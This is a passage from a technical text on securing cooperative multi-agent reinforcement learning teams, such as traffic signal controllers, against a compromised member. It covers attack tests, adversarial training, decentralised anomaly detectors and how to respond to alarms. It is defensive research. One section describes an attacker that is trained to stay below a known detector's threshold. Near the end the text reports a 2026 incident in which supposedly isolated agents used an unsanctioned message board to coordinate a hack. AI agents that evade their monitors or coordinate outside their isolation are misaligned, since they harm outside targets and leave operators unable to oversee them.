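Agents that learn whom to send messages to may come to depend on a few channels. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication when agents learned whom to message using a method called T2MAC. A team of nine has 36 pairs of agents, so 30% would be about 11 pairs.

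The proposed remedy, DMAC, trains an adversary to block the channels whose loss hurts the team most. It rewards the adversary for lowering the team's reward but penalises it for each channel blocked, so the adversary has to be selective. The team then retrains while the adversary blocks channels, and learns to use others. The table shows win rates for teams using T2MAC, counting completion of the traffic task as a win. The attack learned to send the messages that most reduced the team's reward.

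| Defence | StarCraft, no attack | StarCraft, attack | Traffic, no attack | Traffic, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 27.8% | 91.7% | 45.8% |
| AME | 82.2% | 37.6% | 91.9% | 50.8% |
| R-MACRL | 80.9% | 33.2% | 90.8% | 47.4% |
| DMAC | 83.7% | 60.4% | 93.8% | 70.4% |

AME combines decisions based on different subsets of the messages, and R-MACRL tries to detect false messages and reconstruct the originals. DMAC protected the teams better than either method and slightly improved their performance when there was no attack. Even with DMAC, attacks left the StarCraft team's win rate more than 20 percentage points below normal.

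DMAC also spread communication more evenly across channels. In StarCraft, average channel use hardly changed, but use of the quietest channel rose from 8.2 to 15.2 and use of the busiest fell from 47.3 to 42.5. This more even spread may explain the improvement, but retraining with missing messages may also have taught the agents to act more cautiously on the messages they receive.

More channels help only if they provide independent information. As with the redundancy filter, teammates who relay a message from controller 2 can confirm what it sent, but not that a column is coming.

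An assessor can test this dependence in the simulator by blocking one link at a time and measuring how much the return falls. The five fully connected controllers have ten links. If blocking the link between controllers 2 and 3 lowers the return by 20 points and blocking any other link lowers it by 2, the link between 2 and 3 needs a backup or the team needs retraining. The assessor should then repeat the test with false messages, because a controller that performs well when a message is missing may still act on a false one.

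### Finding a second source

The assessor should list the facts outside each controller's view that affect its choice, and identify the source of each fact. Controller 3's choice depends on whether a column is coming, and only junction 2 can report the column's departure. A separate detector halfway along the road would provide a second source if it did not share junction 2's power supply, network or maintenance login.

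Vehicle counts at neighbouring junctions can also be checked against each other, because vehicles that leave junction 2 must turn off, remain on the road or reach junction 3. Suppose that, after allowing for vehicles that turn off, the honest counts at the two junctions differ by about 2 vehicles per step in either direction. A single count falsified by 2 would look normal. But if an attacker hides 2 arriving vehicles at each of 36 steps, the total difference grows to 72 vehicles, whereas independent honest errors would typically add up to about 12. As with the count of blocking phases, the comparison should treat steps with an expected column separately, because an attacker could offset the hidden vehicles by inventing others when the road is empty.

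## Testing and training the team with a compromised member

Comparing vehicle counts can expose a detector that gives false readings, but not a controller that reads its queue correctly and then gives the green light to the wrong traffic. To find out how much damage such a controller can do, an assessor has to let one misbehave in a simulation of the team. The results also show whether the team needs further training to cope with a compromised member.

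### The test, step by step

1. *Fix the clean baseline.* The assessor freezes all five policies, chooses a set of traffic scenarios, and records the team return without an attack and how much it varies between runs.
2. *Replace one member.* A new policy takes over one controller's actions. The other four keep their policies, and nobody alters their detectors or messages.
3. *Try random, selfish and harmful behaviour.* The selfish policy learns to shorten only its own queue. The harmful one learns to lower the team return.
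4. *Repeat over members and seeds.* The assessor attacks each controller in turn, in several teams trained from different random seeds.
5. *Report the worst case as well as the mean.*

Freezing the other policies simplifies the third step, because the teammates become a fixed part of the attacker's environment. An ordinary single-agent algorithm can then train the harmful policy, with the negative of the team's reward as its reward. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proves that a most harmful policy exists in this setting, but training may not find it. The lowest return in the test is therefore only an upper limit on the security value. If the controllers will keep learning on the road, the assessor should repeat the test with learning switched on, because the compromised member can then change its teammates'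 policies too.

For the fourth step, Li and colleagues trained each team from five seeds and attacked every member. A team of five controllers therefore requires 25 attacks per type of behaviour. The table shows invented results for the average number of vehicles waiting, each a mean over five trained teams. Without an attack, the average is 25.

| Controller replaced | Random | Selfish | Learned harmful |
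|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 27 | 31 |
| 2 | 33 | 30 | 58 |
| 3 | 32 | 34 | 47 |
| 4 | 31 | 29 | 42 |
| 5 | 27 | 26 | 32 |

The mean of all 15 figures is 33.8, or 35% above the baseline. But an attacker who can choose a junction would choose junction 2, where the queue more than doubles, to 58. That figure is an average over the five teams, whose individual results might be 44, 50, 55, 66 and 75. Only one of these teams will run on the road, so the assessor also needs the result for that team. The highest of many noisy results is partly due to chance, so it is sensible to repeat the worst case on new traffic before reporting it.

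A fixed timer is a useful fourth behaviour to test because it shows how much the team loses when a member stops cooperating but does no active harm. If the average is 31 vehicles with a timer at junction 2, lost cooperation accounts for 6 of the 33 extra vehicles and active harm for the other 27.

### An early version of the test

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues ran much of this test in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), taking over one agent in each of three simulated tasks. In the first, three agents had to cover three landmarks. In the second, two agents had to reach one of two landmarks without revealing to an opponent which was the target. The third was a StarCraft II battle between two teams of three. The teams in the first two tasks had learned with MADDPG, which uses central critics, and the team in the third with QMIX, which combines the agents' value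 estimates into a joint one.

The compromised agent followed one of four strategies:

- *Random timing* replaced its action with one from a random policy at a set share of steps.
- *Strategic timing* attacked when the agent's normal policy strongly preferred one action, a sign that the choice mattered.
- The *counterfactual* strategy learned actions that would most change what the teammates did next.
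- The *zero-sum* strategy learned to minimise the team's reward.

Each strategy had a white-box version and a black-box version. The black-box version inferred the reward and imitated the agents' policies from recordings of their behaviour. The StarCraft team won 95.5% of its battles without an attack. The table shows its win rate when the attacker changed the agent's actions in a quarter of the steps.

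| Strategy | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Random timing | 32% | 47.5% |
| Strategic timing | 18% | 13.5% |
| Counterfactual | 19% | 13.5% |
| Zero-sum | 21% | 52.8% |

Some of the harm came from the teammates' reactions. In the landmark task, the compromised agent sometimes left a landmark just before a teammate reached one, and the teammate then stayed between two empty landmarks. In StarCraft, the compromised agent sometimes drew a teammate into a fight and then ran away.

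Liu and colleagues report that their attacks cut the team's reward by between 33% (in the landmark task) and 89.6% (in StarCraft). Both figures come from the strategic-timing attack when it altered every step, so timing played no part. The results show how fragile two standard algorithms were, but not how a team trained to resist such attacks would perform. The study is a good model for choosing harmful behaviours, but less so for statistics, because it doesn't report the number of random seeds. It also did not test a selfish member.

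### Failures without an attacker

Teams also fail when every member is honest, and an assessor who doesn't know how often this happens may blame such a failure on an attack. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents DisQ, a method for finding starting situations in which unaltered agents do badly together. DisQ assumes that agents with a common reward predict similar future returns. For each starting situation, it takes every agent's highest value estimate and adds up the differences between all pairs. If controller 3 predicts a return of −80 and the other four controllers predict −60, the four pairs that include controller 3 each differ by 20, so the total is 80.

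The tester first measures this total in 25 ordinary episodes and sets a threshold that about 10% of starting situations should exceed. The simulator then runs only situations above the threshold. Candidate situations can come from random sampling or a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and slightly changes the starting positions that led to the lowest rewards.

Gross and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward was in roughly the lowest 5% of rewards from random testing. The table shows the results for a task in which one agent tells another where to go. Each agent learned separately.

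| Way of choosing tests | Episodes run | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random with DisQ | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic with DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

DisQ made no practical difference in a game where two agents fight zombies. It did worse than random testing for one centrally trained team of three, where only 3.4% of the episodes it chose failed. One reason is that it checks only the start of an episode. In a landmark task with two separately trained agents, 59.5% of failures followed a disagreement that appeared only later. The method needs well-trained agents that each have their own value for each action and share a common reward. It therefore does not suit controllers that are each rewarded for their own queue.

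Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a single agent acting badly may also cause low reward, so low reward does not prove that coordination failed. In the two-agent landmark task, separately trained agents collided in 47.6% of failed episodes, but also in 21.7% of the other episodes.

An accidental failure and an attack can look identical on the road but carry different risks. If controllers 2 and 3 jam the road only in a traffic pattern that occurs once in ten years, an operator may accept that as an accident. But an attacker who can produce the pattern with a few vehicles could jam the road every day. The assessor should therefore check whether someone could deliberately cause each failure that the search finds. Retraining on the pattern may be enough to prevent the accident, but it may not stop an attacker, who can look for another pattern.

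The study also shows that average reward can improve while serious failures become more common, which matters for attack tests. In a coin-collecting game with centrally trained agents, the episodes chosen by genetic search with DisQ had an average reward 28.7% higher than random ones, but their failure rate was 25.0% instead of 8.6%. Gross and colleagues repeated each experiment 25 times and compared the average rewards of whole repetitions, because episodes within a repetition are not independent. Similarly, in an attack test, a thousand episodes with one trained attacker give little evidence of what the next attacker would learn.

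### Training against attacks on the helpers

The usual way to make a team more robust is to include an attacker in its training. But if the attacker disturbs only one agent at a time, the team may learn to rely on the other agents being free to help. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that disturbs one agent and then the agents most likely to help it.

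The attack chooses its first victim at random and replaces that agent's action with the one that most lowers the team's estimated value. To find the teammates likely to help the victim, it calculates how one learning step in response to this drop would change each teammate's action values. It converts the values before and after this step into action probabilities and selects the teammates whose probabilities change most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

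Suppose the attack makes controller 3 hold the main road at red. The learning step would cut controller 2's probability of a main-road green from 73% to 27%, a divergence of about 0.46. Controller 4's probability would fall only from 73% to 65%, a divergence of about 0.02. If the attack can disturb one helper, it targets controller 2 and replaces its action with the most harmful one in each of the next three steps.

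A neural network helps choose when to start an attack by predicting the total loss from attacking at the current step and at each of the next 19. Steps with larger predicted losses are more likely to be chosen. If the predicted loss is 2 points for attacking now and 1 point for each of the other steps, the probability of attacking now is 28% at the setting Lee and colleagues used. A much more random setting would make it 5.5%. Some randomness helps, because a team that always faces attacks at the same critical moments becomes less robust to attacks at other times.

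In the defence, called *WALL*, the team trains as usual, except that the simulator carries out the attacker's replacement actions and the agents learn from the results. In the battles that Lee and colleagues analysed, agents outside the attacked group learned to shield the first victim or spread out to disperse enemy fire.

The table gives average win rates across six StarCraft tasks, with five seeds each. Attacks took up only four or eight steps per battle. The single-target attack uses a varied set of attackers, each of which disturbs one agent at a time. ROMANCE, an earlier defence, trains the team against such attackers, while RARL trains the team against one attacker tailored to it.

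| Training | No attack | Random attack | Single-target attack | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (QMIX) | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| With random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| RARL | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

WALL averaged 93.4% under the Wolfpack attack, including 83.6% in a battle with eight agents a side. In that battle, the figure was 71.5% when the agents learned with VDN instead of QMIX.

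This attacker has more reach than a compromised controller because it can disturb several members in turn. On the road, it would need access to the roadside network. WALL may therefore suit an attack through that network better than a takeover of controller 2 for a whole day. These tests did not cover such a takeover.

### Acting on a belief about each teammate

Li and colleagues instead train agents to judge which teammates are compromised and adapt to them. They treat the problem as a *Bayesian game*, in which players don't know one another's types but form beliefs about them. Here, an agent's type is either honest or compromised, and is fixed at the start of each episode. At most one agent is compromised.

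In the earlier choice between relying on controller 2 and hedging, hedging is better if the chance that controller 2 does harm exceeds 37.5%. Suppose controller 3 starts with a 10% belief that controller 2 is compromised, and that an honest controller 2 withholds a column in 20% of cases, while a compromised one does so in 80%. Each withheld column then multiplies the odds of a compromise by four. After one, the belief is 31% and controller 3 still relies on controller 2. After two, it is 64%, so controller 3 hedges. If controller 2 then releases a column, the belief falls back to 31%.

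A policy based only on the initial 10% probability would keep relying on controller 2 no matter how many columns that controller withheld. Li and colleagues prove that, as an episode becomes infinitely long, the best belief-based policy does at least as well against the worst attacker as the best policy based on initial probabilities. The proof assumes that agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and that every type has a nonzero initial probability.

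The proof relies on beliefs converging to the truth, which requires compromised agents to behave differently from honest ones often enough. A controller that behaves normally all morning and then blocks one emergency vehicle gives its neighbours no warning. The result also doesn't cover losses early in an episode, while beliefs are still forming.

Exact updating would require each agent to know its teammates' policies, so the practical version, EIR-MAPPO, trains a neural network to estimate the belief from the agent's own history. During training, the simulator provides the identity of the compromised agent, which can be used to correct the network. The attacker learns faster than the team, so the team always trains against an attacker that has nearly adapted to it. Under certain assumptions, this process converges to an equilibrium with probability 1. A general guarantee for a finite amount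 of training remains an open problem.

The tests used a simple two-state game, a food-gathering task with four agents, and a StarCraft battle of four against three. Starting with an extra soldier was a good choice, because the three honest agents could still match the enemy in number. In a battle of three against three, the team might lose only because its two honest soldiers were outnumbered.

EIR-MAPPO came close to the maximum reward in all three tasks against attackers trained to do as much harm as possible, and it did as well as an ideal version that was given the compromised agent's identity. Li and colleagues also tested random actions, false observations and attackers trained against other teams. Averaged over all the attacks, EIR-MAPPO earned 5.81% more than the other methods in the simple game, 5.88% more in food gathering and 25.45% more in StarCraft.

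In a version without beliefs, when the compromised soldier moved forward, two of its teammates retreated as if it were coming to protect them. This exposed a third, badly injured teammate, and the enemy killed it.

### What robust training costs

A team that prepares for attacks may do worse when there are none. In the Wolfpack tests, RARL lowered the average win rate without an attack from 98.7% to 92.5%. In one task its average was 84.0%, with a standard deviation of 33.7 points across the five seeds, so some training runs probably failed badly. Such losses are not inevitable, since WALL lost nothing and EIR-MAPPO matched ordinary training. However, a win rate close to 100% can hide worse performance, because it doesn't measure how quickly the team wins. Slower performance matters more in traffic control, where a signal controller that hedges against attacks delays traffic every day.

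Protection also tends to be strongest against the attacks used in training. ROMANCE won 87.5% of battles under the single-target attacks it was trained against, but only 59.1% under Wolfpack. WALL, which was trained against Wolfpack, did better than ROMANCE even under single-target attacks. EIR-MAPPO also withstood false observations that were not part of its training. Training against a strong attack can therefore help against others, but these results come from a few simulated games, and an operator cannot assume that it will help against a new kind of attack.

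Training takes more computation because the attacker has to learn as well. WALL also needs a network to predict losses and a search for suitable attack settings. In one task, the team learned less when the attack disturbed four helpers instead of three. Testing adds more computation: training one harmful policy for each controller in five versions of the team takes 25 training runs, or 75 with three attempts each. Repeating the test after robust training brings the total to 150. Mutual-information regularisation, which limits how strongly agents' actions depend on their histories, removes the need for simulated attackers in training, but testing still requires them.

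WALL and EIR-MAPPO also assume a central training system with access to all agents' data. Controllers that learn only from their neighbours would first need this training in a trusted simulator, and later learning on the road could undo some of the protection.

### Recognising a weak test

A team can appear robust because the attacker learned badly. A harmful policy should do at least as much damage as random actions, since it could act at random itself. Some of the attacks in the 2022 study did less. In the white-box test of the hidden-target task, random timing at every step left the nearest agent 0.540 units from the target on average, compared with 0.423 under the zero-sum attack. The team was therefore more vulnerable than the zero-sum result alone suggested.

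An attacker with more knowledge should do at least as well as one with less. In StarCraft, however, the strategic-timing attack cut the reward by 84% in the white-box test and by 89.6% in the black-box test. The difference may be due to chance, or the white-box attack may not have been the strongest available. If an assessor sees this pattern, the harmful policy needs more training or needs to be retrained from scratch several times.

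The choice of task can also weaken a test. If even random actions by one member make the team lose almost every battle, the test cannot distinguish a good defence from a poor one. If the team wins easily without that member, any attack on that member will seem harmless. In the traffic task, the fixed-timer result helps to identify both problems.

A report is also weak evidence if its tests attack only one member, or if it averages results over all members without giving the worst. The same applies if the defence was tested only against the attack used to train it or an attacker trained against the old, undefended team. A real attacker can study the defended team, so the assessor should train a new harmful policy against it. The assessor can also check the attack method by planting a known weakness, such as making controller 3 give the side street a long green whenever controller 2 switches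 three times in a row. If the harmful policy at junction 2 doesn't learn to exploit this, the method may miss other weaknesses too.

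## Monitoring the team in operation

A test covers only the harmful policies that the assessor trained, and an attacker may take over a controller long after the controller has passed the test. Someone therefore has to monitor the team in operation. BehaviorGuard does this by comparing each policy with clean runs. Teammates can also do some of this monitoring, because each can learn what to expect from the others.

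### Teammates that predict one another

*Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) presents a three-part detector that needs no central monitor.

1. *Prediction.* Each agent has a recurrent neural network (one with memory) for each teammate. From the agent's own observations and actions so far, the network estimates the probability of each action the teammate could take next.
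2. *Scoring.* The agent compares the teammate's real action with the prediction and averages the result over the last w steps.
3. *Alarm.* If the average falls below a threshold, the agent treats the teammate as compromised.

The normality score is

score = average over w steps of ln(p(action taken) / p(most likely action))

Suppose controller 3 predicts that controller 2 will give the main road green with probability 0.8 and the side street with probability 0.2. A main-road green scores ln(0.8/0.8) = 0, and a side-street green scores ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If the prediction is 50:50, both actions score 0, so the score does not penalise a teammate when the observer cannot tell which action is more likely. If the prediction is 80:20 at every step, an honest controller 2 averages −0.28, while one that gives the side street green in 60% of steps averages −0.83.

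At a fixed threshold, a shorter window detects an attack sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose the threshold is −0.5 and the attack begins after 100 honest steps. An average over the whole episode takes about 67 more steps (11 minutes) to cross the threshold, because the honest steps dilute the harmful ones. A 30-step window takes about 12 steps. But an honest controller would also cross the threshold in about 2.6% of 30-step windows, which means a false alarm in at least a quarter of all hours. Lowering the threshold would prevent these false alarms but slow detection again. When Kazari and colleagues held false alarms at 1% in their StarCraft tests, short windows led to slower detection.

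The observer must see its teammate's real action, since a compromised controller could misreport its own signal. On the road, controller 3 would need a camera or a sensor on junction 2's lamps. If each controller monitors every other, five controllers need 20 predictors and a hundred would need 9,900. Monitoring only neighbours would reduce the number. The predictors also learn from fixed policies, so a team that keeps learning would have to keep retraining them.

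### How well prediction works

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on four simulated tasks, with one compromised agent in each. One attack replaced the agent's actions with harmful ones, and the other falsified its observations. The table gives the AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well the detector's scores separate attacked episodes from clean ones. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

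| Task | Agents | Harmful actions | False observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, smaller battle | 5 | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft, larger battle | 10 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Chasing prey | 3 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Gathering food | 5 | 0.979 | 0.873 |

In the larger battle, where episodes lasted up to 150 steps, the agents detected both attacks in under ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. Detection took a larger share of the episode in the chase, where agents have only five actions and the predictors assign them almost equal probabilities at first. A signal controller with two actions could be even harder to monitor.

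The detector catches false observations through their effect on the victim's actions. An alarm about controller 2 therefore does not show whether someone has hijacked the controller itself or only the sensor that supplies its observations.

### An attacker who knows the detector

These attackers made no attempt to hide. Kazari and colleagues therefore trained another that knows every predictor and threshold. Its reward at each step is

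−(team reward) + sum over observers of λ × (step's normality score)

The weight λ sets how cautious the attacker is. Suppose controller 2 can add 8 vehicles to the queues by holding back a column, but its four teammates each expect a release with probability 0.9. Holding the column scores ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2 with each teammate. If the four weights add up to 1, the attacker gains 8 − 2.2 = 5.8 and holds the column. If they add up to 4, holding it would score 8 − 4 × 2.2 = −0.8, so the attacker behaves normally. This more cautious attacker still does harm when its teammates are unsure. If they expect a release with probability only 0.6 and holding the column adds 3 vehicles, the attacker gains 3 − 4 × 0.41 = 1.4 by holding it.

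In three of the four tasks, attacks that were harder to detect also did less harm. In the fourth, food gathering, an attacker that tried to avoid detection did as much damage as one that ignored the detector, and the agents caught the evasive attacker in only about 20% of episodes. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may have too little in common for them to judge one another, or that the task may need such exact cooperation that a small deviation ruins it. Both explanations could apply to the five controllers, which have separate detectors and depend on each other's timing.

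The paper also proves an upper limit on the harm from any attack whose expected score always stays above the threshold. The limit is the solution to a simplified version of the attacker's problem. In practice, a learning algorithm has to search for that solution, and if it finds a weaker attack, the operator will underestimate the possible harm.

### Detection on simulated traffic grids

*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tested detectors on simulated grids of 25 and 100 signal-controlled junctions. The detectors look for junctions that stand out from the rest, so they need records from the whole grid. One source of evidence is a graph showing which actions each controller takes in each kind of situation and what it does next. The other is how strongly the trained policy favours communicating over each link. The table gives the AUC, averaged over tests with 10%, 20% and 30% of junctions compromised.

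| Detector | 25 junctions, inverted queue readings | 25 junctions, one fixed phase | 100 junctions, inverted queue readings | 100 junctions, one fixed phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour graph only | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.503 | 0.895 |
| Both sources, equal weights | 0.752 | 0.364 | 0.388 | 0.742 |
| Both sources, one anomaly detector | 0.636 | 0.592 | 0.571 | 0.905 |
| Unusual observations only | 0.620 | 0.337 | 0.628 | 0.705 |

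No detector was best in every test. The one that did best against inverted readings on the small grid did worse than chance on the large grid, so the small-grid results would have been a poor basis for choosing a detector for the large one.

A detector with a high AUC can still make many mistakes. With 10% of the large grid's junctions stuck on one phase, the best detector had an AUC of 0.982, but on average 2.4 of the ten junctions it flagged were honest. Murimi set the number of junctions to flag from the true proportion of compromised ones, which a real operator would not know. The paper leaves the choice of threshold to future work.

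Picking out the junctions with the lowest reward did no better than chance in any test. Murimi points out that congestion spreads, so a low reward at one junction may result from trouble elsewhere. But the AUC was exactly 0.500 every time, which might simply mean that the recorded rewards did not differ between junctions.

### Tracing where a failure began

An agent's action often affects the outcome through other agents' responses, as the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes. The first agent to look abnormal may therefore be reacting to another agent's failure. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, developed a two-stage method for finding the agent that failed first.

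The first stage checks for agents whose decisions have become fragile. For each agent, it calculates the loss, −ln(probability), of the action the policy currently prefers. It then changes the observation slightly and compares the new loss with a linear extrapolation from the old one. A large gap between the two means that small changes in the observation can have a disproportionate effect on the agent's policy.

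Suppose controller 3's preference for a main-road green follows a logistic curve, and one more waiting vehicle moves it one unit along the curve. The forecast error is 0.018 if the controller starts at a probability of 95%, but 0.109, more than six times as large, if it starts at 60%. The method flags an agent when its error rises well above the range seen in fault-free runs, and the first agent flagged becomes the suspect.

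The second stage checks whether a teammate caused the suspect's trouble. It uses a critic that takes all the agents' actions as input, and calculates two things for each teammate:

- how strongly a small change in the teammate's action would affect the suspect's predicted value
- whether the effect would grow or level off as the change became larger

Where the effect grows, the method adds up how far the teammate's own forecast error departed from normal over the preceding steps. It then moves to the teammate with the largest total and repeats the search until it finds no significant earlier influence. This produces a graph of how the failure spread.

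In one example, Shefin and colleagues attacked agent 3 in a team of five from step 5 to step 8. The first alarm came from agent 1 at step 7, while agent 3's own signal hardly rose. The second stage traced the failure back to agent 3.

The tests used 500 episodes of a landmark task with three agents, 500 with five agents, and 100 episodes of a three-agent StarCraft battle. The first stage identified the right agent in 84.0% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the task and training algorithm, and both stages together did so in 88.2% to 99.4%. When the first stage flagged a victim before the source, the second stage corrected 40.1% to 70.8% of the errors.

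The method assumes that each failure starts with a single agent, so two colluding controllers could defeat it. It also needs reliable records for each agent and a critic that sees every agent's actions, which the five controllers may not have. Nguyen and colleagues list a related threat, in which several agents update a shared record at the same time and a monitor cannot tell which of them made a given change.

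### What experience cannot certify

Detection and tracing both depend on a member doing something unusual, so neither can find a compromised controller that has behaved well so far. Sun and Wang prove that such a controller can also keep the team from learning how to protect itself.

In this model, a central planner announces a joint action at every step. A fixed, unknown group of compromised members sees the joint action and can overwrite its own part of it. The team sees the announced action, the reward and the next state, but not who is compromised or which actions were carried out.

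Let W(π) be the security value of policy π, as defined earlier, and let v* be the highest security value of any policy. In episode k, the team uses policy πₖ and earns mₖ on average against what the hidden members actually do. Over K episodes, three sums describe how the team is doing:

- *Return regret* is the sum of v* − mₖ. It compares what the team earns with the best possible guarantee.
- *Security regret* is the sum of v* − W(πₖ). It compares what the team's policies guarantee with the best possible guarantee.
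- The *response gap* is the sum of mₖ − W(πₖ). It measures how much worse the hidden members could have made things.

Security regret equals return regret plus the response gap. In the earlier choice between relying on controller 2 and hedging, hedging guarantees 5 points per episode, so v* = 5. Relying guarantees 0 but earns 10 while controller 2 helps. After 100 episodes of relying, the team has earned twice the best guarantee, so return regret is −500. But relying still guarantees 0, so the response gap is 1,000 and security regret is 500.

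#### Two roads with the same history

Sun and Wang's proof uses two cases that produce identical records. In traffic terms, controller 3 chooses plan A or plan B, and controller 2, which everyone knows is compromised, can help or obstruct. The table gives the reward on two possible roads.

| Controller 3's plan | Controller 2 helps, either road | Controller 2 obstructs, first road | Controller 2 obstructs, second road |
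|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The secure choice is plan A on the first road and plan B on the second, and each guarantees 1 point. But if controller 2 always helps, every episode earns 1 point on both roads, whichever plan the team uses, so the team cannot learn which road it is on, however many of these episodes it runs.

Suppose the team picks plan A with probability 0.7. The team then guarantees 0.7 on the first road and 0.3 on the second, which fall short of 1 by 0.3 and 0.7. The two shortfalls add up to 1 per episode whatever the probability, and so to 1,000 over 1,000 episodes. The expected security regret is therefore at least 500 on at least one of the roads. This regret grows linearly with the number of episodes because the team never learns anything that would reduce it. Return regret stays at zero on both roads.

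A camera on junction 2's lamps would be no use, because it would only show controller 2 helping. A simulation in which a test policy obstructs at junction 2 could tell the two roads apart, if the simulator accurately models what happens then. Good behaviour in service therefore cannot replace the attack tests run beforehand.

#### What the proposed learner guarantees

Sun and Wang also describe a learner whose expected return regret is at most of the order of

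H²S√(AK)

ignoring logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound on total regret is only about ten times as large, so the bound on the average per episode falls to about a tenth. In the long run, the team therefore earns at least v* on average, whatever the hidden members do. The learner achieves this without identifying them.

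The learner's expected security regret is at most the same bound plus the expected response gap. If the hidden members do as much harm as they can in every episode, the gap is zero and the learner's policies approach the best guarantee. The team earns good returns if they hold back, but it may remain vulnerable.

The guarantee requires several assumptions:

- a central planner chooses the whole team's policy
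- everyone can see the state, and the numbers of states and actions are finite
- the same members remain compromised throughout
- before each episode, the learner can almost exactly solve a difficult optimisation problem, for which Sun and Wang give no efficient method

The five controllers do not meet the first two conditions. Even if they did, with 360 steps, 59,049 states, 32 joint actions and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the constants in the proof would give a useful bound only after about 6 × 10²² one-hour episodes. The learner might do much better in practice, but the proof does not guarantee it.

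### Responding to an alarm

Stopping learning is the least disruptive response, since a false alarm only delays the team's adaptation. It prevents further poisoning but does not stop harmful actions or undo errors the team has already learned, so the operator also needs saved policies from before the suspected attack.

Isolating a member can mean ignoring its messages or taking away its control of the lamps. Murimi tried ignoring messages by cutting the communication links of flagged junctions. This did not meet the study's criteria for success in all conditions, and in one test with noisy sensors it made matters significantly worse. Cutting links also leaves a hijacked controller in charge of its junction. Taking away control requires a separate device that can run the lamps on a fixed timer.

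The whole road can also fall back to fixed timers, which makes sense if the operator cannot tell which controller is compromised. The table continues the invented example from the attack tests, in which an average of 40 vehicles are waiting when all five junctions use timers.

| Response | Vehicles waiting if controller 2 is compromised | Vehicles waiting if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on, or only stop learning | 58 | 25 |
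| Timer at junction 2 | 31 | 31 |
| Timers at all five junctions | 40 | 40 |

A timer at junction 2 reduces the number of waiting vehicles by 27 if the alarm is right and increases it by 6 if the alarm is wrong, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above 6/33, or about 18%. For timers at all five junctions, the threshold is 15/33, or about 45%. Suppose an attack is certain but its source is not, and isolating the wrong controller leaves 55 vehicles waiting. Isolating one controller is then better than using timers everywhere only if the operator is at least 62.5% sure that it is the source.

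A single alarm may not reach these levels. Suppose the monitor detects 98% of attacks in an hour, wrongly flags each honest controller in 1% of hours, and each controller has a one in 1,000 chance of being compromised. The road then has a false alarm about every 20 hours, and a flagged controller has only a 9% chance of being compromised. If the monitor flags it again in the next hour, the chance rises to about 91%, if the errors are independent. Roadworks could cause two false alarms in a row, so the operator should first check for an ordinary explanation. The operator could reasonably stop learning at the first alarm and isolate the controller at the second. If the possible harm includes vehicles on a railway crossing, the operator should isolate the controller at the first alarm.

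Attackers can also exploit the response to an alarm. In Kazari and colleagues' tests, one teammate's alarm was enough to flag an agent, and all the observers were honest. Under the same rule, a compromised controller 2 could falsely accuse controller 3 and have it isolated. Requiring two accusers would prevent this, but on a road where controllers can observe only adjacent junctions, only controller 2 can accuse controller 1, so the rule would never isolate controller 1, even if it were compromised.

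The one in 1,000 chance is a guess, because no attack on a deployed team of cooperative learners appears to be on public record. Sun and Wang call the threat "not hypothetical", but they support this with researchers' experiments. The lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety, because an attack on a team without a monitor could be mistaken for ordinary congestion.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a much-discussed 2026 incident in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the company Hugging Face. The incident does not fill the gap noted above, because those agents attacked an outside target, whereas the threat to a signal team is that an attacker corrupts a member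 whose cooperation the others depend on.

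## Assessing traffic, power and robot systems

How quickly an operator must act on an alarm depends on what the agents control. A hijacked car can crash within seconds, while a hijacked traffic signal mostly causes delays, as long as it cannot show green to conflicting traffic. An assessor therefore has to trace each attack to the lamps, brakes, voltages or wheels it affects and find out what would limit the harm there.

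### Learned traffic signals

In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) simulated learned signal control on a grid of nine junctions modelled on part of central Athens. Each junction receives 79 numbers. Of these, 64 describe the approaching traffic, including the distance and speed of the nearest vehicles and the share of vehicles that are queuing. The other 15 give the signal phase at the junction and its four neighbours, the time since each last changed, and whether each is changing now.

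All nine junctions share one policy. This speeds up learning, but a false reading that misleads one junction may also mislead the others. The policy picks one of eight phases at random, using learned probabilities, so the junctions explore as they train.

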